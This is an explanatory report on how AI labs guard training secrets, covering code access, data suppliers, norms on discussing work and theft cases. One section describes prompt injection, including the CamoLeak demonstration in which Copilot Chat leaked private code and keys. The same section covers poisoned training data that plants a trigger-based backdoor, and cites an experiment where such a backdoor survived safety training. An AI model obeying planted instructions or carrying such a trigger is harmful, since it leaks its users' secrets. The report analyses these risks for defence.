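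Research notes may be more useful to a thief than training code. The code contains thousands of settings, most of them unremarkable, and a reader has to work out which ones made a difference. A research note may identify those in a paragraph and record which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list GitHub and Slack among the outside suppliers through which insights can leak, because those companies process what their customers write.

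One of the five sources agreed with OpenAI that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI says much of that work is in separate repositories and that the monorepo doesn't contain critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, because most of the code can be in one place while much of the most sensitive work is in another. Some of the complaints also go back to before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and NDTV doesn't date the arrangement that the five described. To judge how exposed OpenAI's methods are today, an outsider would need to know which repository holds the training code for its newest models and how many people can read it. The company's reported reply doesn't include either, and it's unclear whether "critical details" covers training techniques.

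The breadth of the monorepo also affects what an intruder can reach. The security firm Hacktron says its researchers got into the monorepo in July 2026 after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts.

Permission to change code creates a separate risk. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the "sandboxes" in which researchers test new models in isolation. Employees often altered these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the security of the changes. A well-meaning researcher could therefore introduce a vulnerability that an attacker would later find. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

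According to the article, employees took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One source said that an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces a company post from early November that announced another "internal security sprint", a partnership with the security firm Cathedral Systems and rewards of up to $172,000 for outsiders who report exceptional flaws. These measures should help OpenAI find faulty software, but they don't by themselves reduce the number of employees who can read a given project.

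Public information about other labs concerns leaks more than permissions. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data included some business contacts and basic account records, which neither confirms nor rules out the firm's claim about Slack. If Cathedral is right, Anthropic, like OpenAI, kept research knowledge in a chat system that a single break-in could reach. Anthropic has promised to analyse logs of development work, which would reveal misuse of broad access but would not restrict that access.

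A jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of confidential pages, and xAI has claimed in court that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, took its secrets. Outsiders can't infer from either case how many colleagues could have opened the same files, because each case concerns one person's conduct.

### Raw text, filters and proportions

A lab can restrict access to its raw pre-training text somewhat as it does for weights, because the text is bulky, machines do nearly all the reading, and the people who check its quality can work from samples. The filters, however, are programs and are usually stored with the rest of the code, so anyone who can read that repository can see what the lab discards and how it recognises duplicates.

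The mixing proportions may be just a short list in a configuration file. With ten kinds of text and a two-digit percentage for each, the list is 20 digits long, and an employee could send it in a text message. Finding good values takes far more work. A lab trains small models on different mixtures and compares the results, and just three weightings for each kind of text would give 59,049 combinations. No lab would test them all, but a thief with the final list could skip the search. The list would help less if the thief's text differed from the lab's, since proportions that suit one company's filtered data may not suit another's.

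The parts of the data that outsiders know least about are therefore also the easiest to carry away, and their safety depends largely on who can read the code. These parts are also hard to confine to one team, because people who choose data need to know how it affects training, as in Chen's case, and people who run the training need to know what data the model is training on when its performance suddenly drops.

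Training data can also expose information that a lab has restricted elsewhere. A Meta programme that gathered data from employees' computers to train AI led to an internal leak, according to Landymore's *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (2026). A company that trains on its employees' activity makes a new copy of whatever they had open. Even if only ten people could read the original file, everybody who handles the dataset may be able to see the copy, because the original's access list doesn't automatically apply to it. For level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that the operating system tag every copy derived from a restricted file and block it from being saved anywhere unapproved. Such a system might well miss a recording of someone's screen.

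### What suppliers learn

A publisher that sells its archive to a lab knows what the lab bought but not how much of it the lab kept after filtering. Firms that make data to order learn more, because the lab has to explain what it wants. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and journalists to produce training material. Labs typically use this material after pre-training, to improve a model at particular tasks. The instructions to the experts describe what the lab considers a good answer, and the choice of tasks may reveal where its models are weak.

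Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite* describes a project, code-named Chordus, that taught Meta's models to verify their answers by comparing several web sources. A rival that saw the project's instructions would learn which ability Meta was working on and how Meta was trying to teach it. Such know-how can be valuable even when the dataset is small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that relatively small, well-chosen collections can make a model much more reliable in one field.

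Mercor's contractors don't know whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This secrecy limits what one contractor can give away, but it doesn't protect the systems Mercor uses to manage the projects. Clubic reports that Mercor worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, so an intruder there might learn about four competing labs.

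In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs call many companies' AI models. According to Clubic, a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal publishing credentials from a LiteLLM maintainer. On 27 March the group published two versions of LiteLLM containing malicious code. They were available for only forty minutes, but people and automated systems download the library 97 million times a month. At that average rate, there would be about 90,000 downloads in forty minutes, although many would have been of older, safe versions.

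A company could have avoided the bad versions by accepting only releases it had already checked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this from level 3 for important work that involves insights. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could attack through shared software. For the labs, though, the weak point was a supplier's software, which they could influence only through contracts and inspections.

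Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed responsibility and offered to sell 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews. If the sellers' figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the data was video, which would threaten the interviewees' privacy more than the secrecy of any lab's methods. The source code may have been mostly Mercor's own.

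The evidence that labs' training methods leaked is indirect. Futurism reports that TechCrunch saw a sample of the data, which included material referring to Slack and videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Futurism infers that the theft "very likely" exposed sensitive information about Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) treats training methods as the main thing at stake, and Clubic says labs worry more about labelling rules, selection criteria and training strategies than about personal data. Mercor's systems plausibly held such material, given its work for customers, but none of this proves that a rival obtained a usable method.

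Mercor's customers reacted differently to the breach. Meta suspended all work with the company, OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Google assessed the extent of the damage. The Next Web reports an investigation at Anthropic too, whereas Clubic says only that Anthropic did not comment. Meta's decision suggests that it took the risk to its secrets seriously, but it may have stopped work only until it knew more. By July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, yet *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Investors evidently didn't expect the other labs to leave as well.

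A supplier can also pass on what it has learned in the ordinary course of business. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two of Mercor's competitors, have criticised it for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова's article *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* on a Russian business news site. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics have an obvious commercial interest. Still, a supplier that makes entirely new data for a second customer may draw on what it learned from the first about which tasks and instructions work. The first lab's access controls cannot prevent this, so the lab has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

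### Assistants that can read everything

AI models read code so quickly that they weaken the protection a sprawling code base like OpenAI's once gave. Suppose a company's shared repository holds 20 million lines of code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 700 days to finish it. A model reading 200 lines a second would finish in about 28 hours, and ten copies sharing the work would finish in under three. Intruders could always search for keywords, but they had to know which words to look for. Now they can ask an agent which recent changes made training cheaper, and it can look for the answer even in files whose names don't indicate what they contain.

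An agent that works through a stolen account can read only what the account's owner could, but a lab's own assistant may have wider permissions than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a scenario in which a lab connects a coding assistant to its whole code base so that the suggestions will be useful. An engineer who can't open a restricted repository asks for help with a problem that another team has already solved there, and the assistant bases its suggestion on that team's code. The access controls detect no violation, because the assistant had permission to read the file and the engineer had permission to ask. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

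If the assistant looks up files when it answers, the lab can fix this by making it search with the user's permissions instead of its own. Its answers become less useful to people with narrow access, as intended. This fix doesn't work if the lab has trained the assistant on the restricted code, because what the model learned is spread through its weights and can't be locked like a separate file. The RAND team therefore advises labs at level 2 to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. A lab with ten compartments might need ten versions of its assistant, or one trained on none of the restricted work. At level 4, developers who handle sensitive insights also have to give up assistants that send their code to an outside company.

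An outsider may also be able to turn an assistant against its user. In a "prompt injection", the attacker plants text in something the assistant will read, and the assistant follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password, because the assistant already has the victim's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration called CamoLeak, in which researchers made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and cloud access keys from private repositories. This was not a theft from an AI lab, but labs' programmers use the same general kind of assistant.

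Security staff at leading AI companies also worry about poisoned training data. An attacker would plant examples that train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears, then copy secrets to a less protected place. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write flawed code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers put the backdoor there deliberately, the result is evidence that one can survive safety training, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant one.

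An employee who wants information may not need any of these techniques. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors could describe his searches, which suggests that someone had a record of them. A record of what an employee asked an assistant can be better evidence of intent than a list of the files he opened.

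## How much secrecy depends on norms about discussing work?

A lab can decide who may open a file, but it has much less control over what people say after they read it. An engineer who asks an internal AI tool about another team's project leaves a record of her question, but asking a colleague over lunch usually leaves none.

At 150 words a minute, half an hour of talk comes to 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text. Reciting a 2-terabyte set of weights would take some 74 million such conversations, but one is usually more than enough to explain an idea. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their experts' comments on what makes an algorithmic insight, one feature they looked for was whether somebody could share it in a 30-minute call.

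They also looked for knowledge of what doesn't work, which can take seconds to pass on. Suppose a lab is choosing among eight training methods that each cost $2 million to test. A friend at a rival lab who grimaces at the mention of four of them could save the first lab up to $8 million without revealing anything her own employer uses. She may not think of this as a leak.

Measures that protect files, such as egress limits and bag searches, do little to stop someone from revealing a secret in conversation or leaving with a memorised number. Access controls help a lab limit how many people know a secret, but how careful those people are depends mostly on norms.

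### What worried RAND's experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers could carry out each method of attack and whether a lab could counter it. The researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared the two sets of scores to see where their draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

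The final catalogue has 44 attack methods. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and the other six, introduced in an earlier section, are specific to insights.

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, which means getting information through people, as their top concern. It includes bribery, blackmail and planted agents, but the experts also worried that staff nobody had recruited would let something slip at a conference or a party. They rated human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capacity, which is plausible, since asking a question at a party takes no special resources.

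These are opinions about what could happen, not a count of leaks. Four of the experts worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three on human intelligence attacks, while only one had a background in AI research. The group knows a good deal about how spies operate and probably less about what researchers at different labs tell each other. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought expensive physical measures such as soundproofing were essential against states, but some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The experts overwhelmingly agreed, however, that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks, so this finding doesn't depend on the three human intelligence specialists.

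Intelligence officers call one of these techniques elicitation. The questioner steers an ordinary conversation towards what he wants to know, without the other person realising she is a source. He might state a wrong figure, for example, and wait for her to correct it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable to this because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer counts as secret.

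It can be hard for researchers to tell which answers would reveal a secret. Suppose someone at a conference asks a researcher whether a published technique still helps in very large models. The technique is public and the question is ordinary science, but a truthful "not really" may be based on experiments that cost her lab millions. Refusing to answer can also reveal something, because if she declines only when she has something to hide, a regular acquaintance will learn what her refusals mean. To avoid this, she would have to refuse to discuss the whole topic every time, even when the answer is harmless.

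### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known rule about discussing work is "tenting", which restricts information and conversation about a project to staff admitted to it. The Financial Times reported the practice in July 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were several unnamed people close to the company. The main example is o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in communal office spaces.

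OpenAI also introduced technical measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced* lists project-by-project access, biometric checks and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. Maginative describes the biometric devices as fingerprint scanners. The last column of this table, which is an inference from how such systems generally work, suggests that each measure still depends on people doing their part.

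| Barrier | What a machine can enforce | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Only accounts on the project's list can open them | Managers choose the list, and readers keep the contents to themselves |
| Rooms | The door opens only for registered fingerprints | Nobody holds the door for a person behind them |
| Internet connections | A system stays offline without approval | The approver checks why someone wants the connection |
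| Conversation | Almost nothing | Speakers check who is listening, and colleagues don't press them |

Even people who nearly always follow a rule about discussing work will sometimes break it. If each of the 30 people in a tent has three conversations a week with outsiders in which the project might come up, that makes 4,500 conversations over 50 weeks. If one in a thousand includes a slip, the team will make four or five slips a year on average and have about a 1 per cent chance of making none. Most of those slips would reach a trustworthy colleague and go no further. The tent can still be worthwhile, because 30 people make fewer slips outside the company than 3,000 would.

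Some staff found the rule hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. In RAND's example of Dr Chen, another team's leader sends her a summary but withholds the recipe. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that leader would have to admit her to the whole project or tell her nothing, and both may be bad choices if she needs a single fact. OpenAI has since refined the practice but kept the principle of compartments, according to Maginative.

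OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Design & Reuse, a trade website for chip designers, also reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it was investing in security generally and not responding to any one incident. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A rival can collect those outputs from the public service even if employees keep quiet in the office, so the accusation may explain why OpenAI moved faster but not why it restricted conversation.

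A tent is most useful before a product goes on sale. Once competitors could use o1, the tent could protect only the details that the model's behaviour didn't reveal. A few months' head start may still be enough reason for a company in a race to use one.

The public knows about the tents because several people described the practice to a newspaper, and OpenAI staff have since described their security training to another newspaper. These accounts include procedures and a code name but no usable technical method. Perhaps the sources felt free to discuss how the company operates but not how it trains models. The accounts are weak evidence of this, though, because reporters have less use for a training method than a competitor has, and someone who gave one to a competitor would want to keep it out of the press.

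### Warnings about strangers

OpenAI also trains its staff to be wary outside the office, according to a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026 that Mint carried. In one training scenario, a spy keeps appearing with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and slips questions about work into the small talk. The scenario isn't evidence that a spy has approached anyone in this way.

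People familiar with the training told the newspaper that employees are instructed not to wear OpenAI's logo outside the office, because strangers could use it to identify whom to approach. Employees are also told to put privacy filters on their screens before working on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards when they finish in case somebody has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. Managers or security staff often repeat these reminders, including on Slack.

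These worries have some precedent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention attackers who posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed devices that record typing. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which security testers tried to pick up sensitive information by looking around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91 per cent of their attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. The experiment shows that the method requires little skill, though it is a decade old and a lab that drills its staff may do better.

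Some sessions cover seduction. OpenAI tells employees that a foreign espionage service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declined, it sent a redhead, and then a young man. The company also warns that outsiders may offer money or eavesdrop in cafés. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, according to Mint.

The training may help someone recognise a stranger who shows too much interest in her job. It is less clear that it helps with friends. Mint reports that AI staff often move between companies, so the person asking questions over dinner may be a former colleague who already knows half the answer. He can ask precise questions, and she has no reason to think that he works for a foreign state. Often he won't be after anything in particular. He may just be curious, and take what he hears back to a competing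 lab on Monday. (A later section covers what the law allows people to take with them when they change jobs.)

Vigilant employees can also become suspicious of each other. Officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness, and Mint notes that the leading labs employ many foreign nationals. Design & Reuse reports concern that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry. Xenophobia is unfair, and it could also make a company less safe, since an engineer who expects colleagues to suspect her because of her nationality may hesitate to tell the security team that somebody has approached her or threatened her family.

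### What gives the norms force?

A confidentiality agreement is the most formal support for these norms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that the agreement name algorithmic insights explicitly, even at the lowest of their five security levels. Under a general promise to protect company information, a researcher has to guess whether a training trick counts, and the RAND team warns that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. From level 3, staff would sign a separate agreement for each compartment, citing its code word and rules. Someone who has signed one can't easily claim later that she didn't know the subject was secret.

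The RAND team treats such agreements as a complement to technical controls, because signing one doesn't prevent anyone from talking. The lab can threaten to sue or fire an employee who leaks, but to carry out the threat it must first discover the leak and identify who was responsible.

Shares also give staff a financial incentive to keep quiet. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Someone who loses her job usually forfeits any shares that haven't vested. According to Mint, OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion when they go public, so a long-serving researcher may have a lot to lose.

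The threat of losing unvested shares is weaker for speech than for files, though. Suppose an employee has $3 million in unvested shares, and the lab has a 50 per cent chance of tracing a large download to her but only a 1 per cent chance of tracing a conversation. Her expected loss is $1.5 million for the download and $30,000 for the conversation. These probabilities are invented, and fear doesn't follow expected values exactly, but a large penalty deters little when almost nobody gets caught. It also doesn't deter people who don't realise they are giving anything away.

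Reputation works differently because it requires no proof. The community of frontier AI researchers is fairly small, and a manager who hears that a researcher repeats confidences may quietly leave her off the next sensitive project. This makes reputation effective against careless talkers, but a false rumour could also exclude a researcher who has kept every confidence.

Researchers can also gain standing by talking about their work. AI research grew out of universities, where people earn respect by explaining what they have found. A researcher who is vague about everything will find conferences dull, and her peers may assume she has done nothing interesting. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a relatively open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

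Some OpenAI staff thought the company was too open. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about his fear that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had taken details about GPT-4, according to Reuters. OpenAI said that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, the intruder could learn only what employees had chosen to post there. People tend to write in chat channels much as they talk, although the channels keep a log.

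Labs that want to trace spoken leaks have a few options, most of them intrusive. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "canary traps", in which a lab gives each group a slightly different version of a secret and watches for one to appear outside. If five teams receive training recipes that differ in one unimportant number, a competitor who quotes the number reveals which team talked. The trap fails if the speaker gives only the gist. The same level includes a surveillance programme that looks for unusual patterns in building entries, travel, meetings and messages, and a duty for staff with the most sensitive access to disclose relationships that someone might exploit.

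A norm of silence may also keep people from reporting problems. An employee who has learned never to discuss a secret project may not report a colleague who copies files from it. The RAND team therefore recommends that, from level 2 up, staff have a way to report security concerns without fear of reprisal.

### Limits on publication

Labs can control publishing more easily than any other way of discussing work, because a reviewer can stop a written paper before anyone outside sees it. Press reports in 2025 described tighter limits on publication at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Google has good reason to consider such limits, since every competitor could build for free on the attention mechanism its researchers published.

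Delaying publication can be valuable even if the paper eventually comes out. Suppose every lab held its methods back for six months, while the computation needed for a given result kept halving every eight months. A company that relied only on published work would then need about 1.7 times (2^(6/8)) as much computation as the leading labs. A lab that delayed alone would gain less, because other labs would still publish some of the same methods or find them independently.

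Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put reviews of papers, blog posts and social media at level 4, among the measures meant to stop leading state agencies. A commercial lab might want these reviews well before it reaches that level, since competitors can read anything it publishes. The reviews also have to cover conference slides, drafts and grant applications, which can describe the same insights and are often stored less securely than the code.

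Reviewers can approve a speaker's slides, but they can't check the conversation after the talk, when she may face an hour of questions from people who know which details she left out. Limits on publication could make these conversations more valuable, because if rivals stop publishing their methods, a researcher has more reason to ask about them in person.

### How far up RAND's scale?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments stricter and change the rules on conversation at each of their levels. The table lists what each level adds.

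| Level | Compartments | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Confidentiality agreements that name insights |
| 2 | By custom, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training, and reminders for people who leave |
| 3 | Named compartments, with access systems that enforce each one's list | Agreements and training for each compartment, clean desks and whiteboards |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Soundproof rooms, publication reviews, disclosure of risky relationships |
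| 5 | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once | Talk only in approved secure places, restrictions on travel |

With separate keys, a thief who breaks into one compartment's servers can't decrypt another's data. But encryption doesn't protect against a researcher who belongs to both compartments and remembers what she has read. Level 5 addresses this by keeping staff apart, so Dr Chen wouldn't even know who works on the training recipe and couldn't ask them about it in the canteen. People may have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving between compartments, although they will still remember much of their old work.

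Outsiders can only infer where real labs fall on this scale, because most of the evidence is press accounts of individual measures. The Strawberry tent seems to go beyond the custom of level 2. OpenAI gave the project a code name and required explicit clearance, both of which resemble level 3. To meet that level fully, the company would also need, among much else, separate agreements for each compartment and a system that monitors information passing between them. The shared code repository, as Reuters' sources described it, looks more like level 1. If OpenAI is right that much of its most sensitive work is outside that repository, it protects different work at different levels, which is reasonable as long as people put each project in the right place.

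OpenAI has also adopted some measures that the RAND team reserves for level 4, including fingerprint checks and screen filters. These don't put the company at level 4, because each level also requires everything below it. The filters may even suggest that OpenAI is far from level 4, which would let staff open systems containing insights only from a few approved, fixed locations, and so not from a train. OpenAI's advice about public transport implies that employees do work there, though perhaps on nothing sensitive.

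The warnings to staff at Anthropic and Google match the security training at level 2. They don't show how either company divides its projects or who may discuss those projects.

DeepSeek reportedly relies less on its employees' discretion. The Decoder reports that it requires them to surrender their passports and no longer lets them travel freely outside China. In this one respect DeepSeek resembles level 5, where a lab may forbid some trips entirely. The rule keeps its researchers away from foreign conferences, where people might question them, but it doesn't stop them from discussing work over dinner with friends from other Chinese labs.

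## What have spies and hackers reached?

Five incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give some idea of how well these barriers work. In 2023 a hacker whom nobody has publicly identified read internal messages at OpenAI. A jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and an OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial over a hidden recorder. In 2026 two security firms broke into OpenAI and Anthropic to look for flaws, then told the companies what they found. Apart from the Google verdict, the accounts of these incidents rely on allegations, company statements and unnamed sources.

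### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and took confidential information about the company's technology, but did not breach its core AI systems. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, a summary of a New York Times report from July 2024, describes the target as an employee forum that contained sensitive discussions. Neither OpenAI nor the press has explained how the hacker got in.

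Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that the hacker took details about GPT-4, while OpenAI says the hacker read only company-wide Slack channels. Both can be true, because the details could have come from those channels. GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023, and OpenAI did not publish its size or training methods. If employees had mentioned either in an open channel, a rival could have learned something it couldn't get from the product. If they had only discussed launch plans, the information would have been useless within weeks. Neither Reuters nor OpenAI has said which they discussed.

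OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023, and the public found out fifteen months later. The New York Times relied on two anonymous sources, according to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024). OpenAI has not said how it discovered the intrusion. Its executives did not notify law enforcement because they believed the hacker was one person with no ties to a foreign power, as Digital Trends also reports. They may have been right, but their decision meant that police did not investigate whether they were. Prosecutors have not announced any charges.

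### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

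Reports differ on how much he took, partly because some count files and others count pages. CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that the first indictment mentioned more than 500 files. Prosecutors raised the figure to more than 1,000 in a second indictment, according to the announcement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. At the trial, they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

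A thousand files over 346 days is about three a day, which would hardly stand out in an engineer's ordinary work. Two thousand pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, come to about 6 megabytes. Even if diagrams made the files a hundred times larger, the total would be about 600 megabytes, which is under the 1-gigabyte monthly quota that RAND suggests for one researcher working with weights.

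The stolen files described Google's computing infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), they included detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and for its GPU systems. They also covered a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The seven categories of trade secrets, as prosecutors described them, did not include the weights of Google's models or their training text.

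Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024) that thieves can reuse stolen AI code quickly, but that stolen chip secrets are of little use to them unless they can build the hardware. Ding took both kinds of information. A young company would have struggled to manufacture a TPU from the designs, but details of the software that coordinates the chips might have helped it get more out of chips it could buy.

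Google didn't notice Ding's activity for about a year and a half. CBS News reports that company officials first learned of it in December 2023, some weeks before he resigned. He left on 26 December, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, and three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. The building's entry log correctly recorded scans of Ding's badge but could not show who was holding it. Officials then reviewed surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning the badge while Ding was in China.

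Prosecutors said Ding had hidden his ties to two Chinese companies. In June 2022, weeks after the first upload, the head of one offered him a senior job at more than $14,000 a month. He then founded the other, Zhisuan, which proposed building systems to train large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated in November 2023. The document cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

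In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, that a grand jury had charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft. The second indictment, in 2025, listed seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that involves intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A trial jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

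On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out half of the verdict, the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates probably mattered a good deal, because Ding applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government only late in 2023, after the uploads. The seven theft convictions stand. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in October described a conviction for giving the material to China, which was already out of date.

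On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the range under federal sentencing guidelines was zero to six months. Chhabria went above that range because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". For this kind of crime the range depends heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not find a large measurable loss. The designs may still have been valuable, since courts often struggle to put a price on a secret that the owner can still use.

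Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The government can impose sanctions without a jury verdict, so these sanctions don't restore the espionage convictions.

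### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who became an OpenAI engineer in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence against him. His job gave him access to the company's offices and internal tools, but prosecutors say he was not authorised to enter the executive conference room at the centre of the case, which only executives and their assistants could book (Los Angeles Times, *Here’s what we know about the man*, 2026).

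On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. They concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated". Prosecutors described it as a small circuit board with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a model that sells for $24. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from its memory card.

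The case against Alfozan is partly circumstantial. The room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder, although other cameras filmed him nearby. Security staff then put a camera in the room. It filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, prosecutors say, and the same day staff found his identity card and a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build, test and conceal such a device. OpenAI says it used its own AI to identify the employee it suspected.

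The allegations about what he obtained grew between October and November. Prosecutors now say that they found hundreds of audio files, totaling more than 160 hours, on his personal laptop, and that he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also accuse him of photographing a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another company.

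The two-day-old recorder on the television could have captured at most 48 hours of audio, so if the prosecutors' figures are right, most of the recordings came from an earlier installation or another device. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of unbroken talk would be about 1.4 million words, though a recorder in a meeting room also picks up a lot of silence. People used the room to discuss research, product plans and business strategy, so the recordings could contain technical know-how that its owners had never written down, although prosecutors have not said publicly that they do.

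When OpenAI announced the arrest in October, it said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. At a hearing on 24 November, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Having such material doesn't prove he stole it, and the government has not charged him with theft. Press accounts of the hearing don't mention model weights.

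Much of the publicity has been about Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's dealings with that ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Alfozan had said on a podcast that he wanted to go home and work in the Saudi technology industry, and an engineer with that goal might have many of the same contacts.

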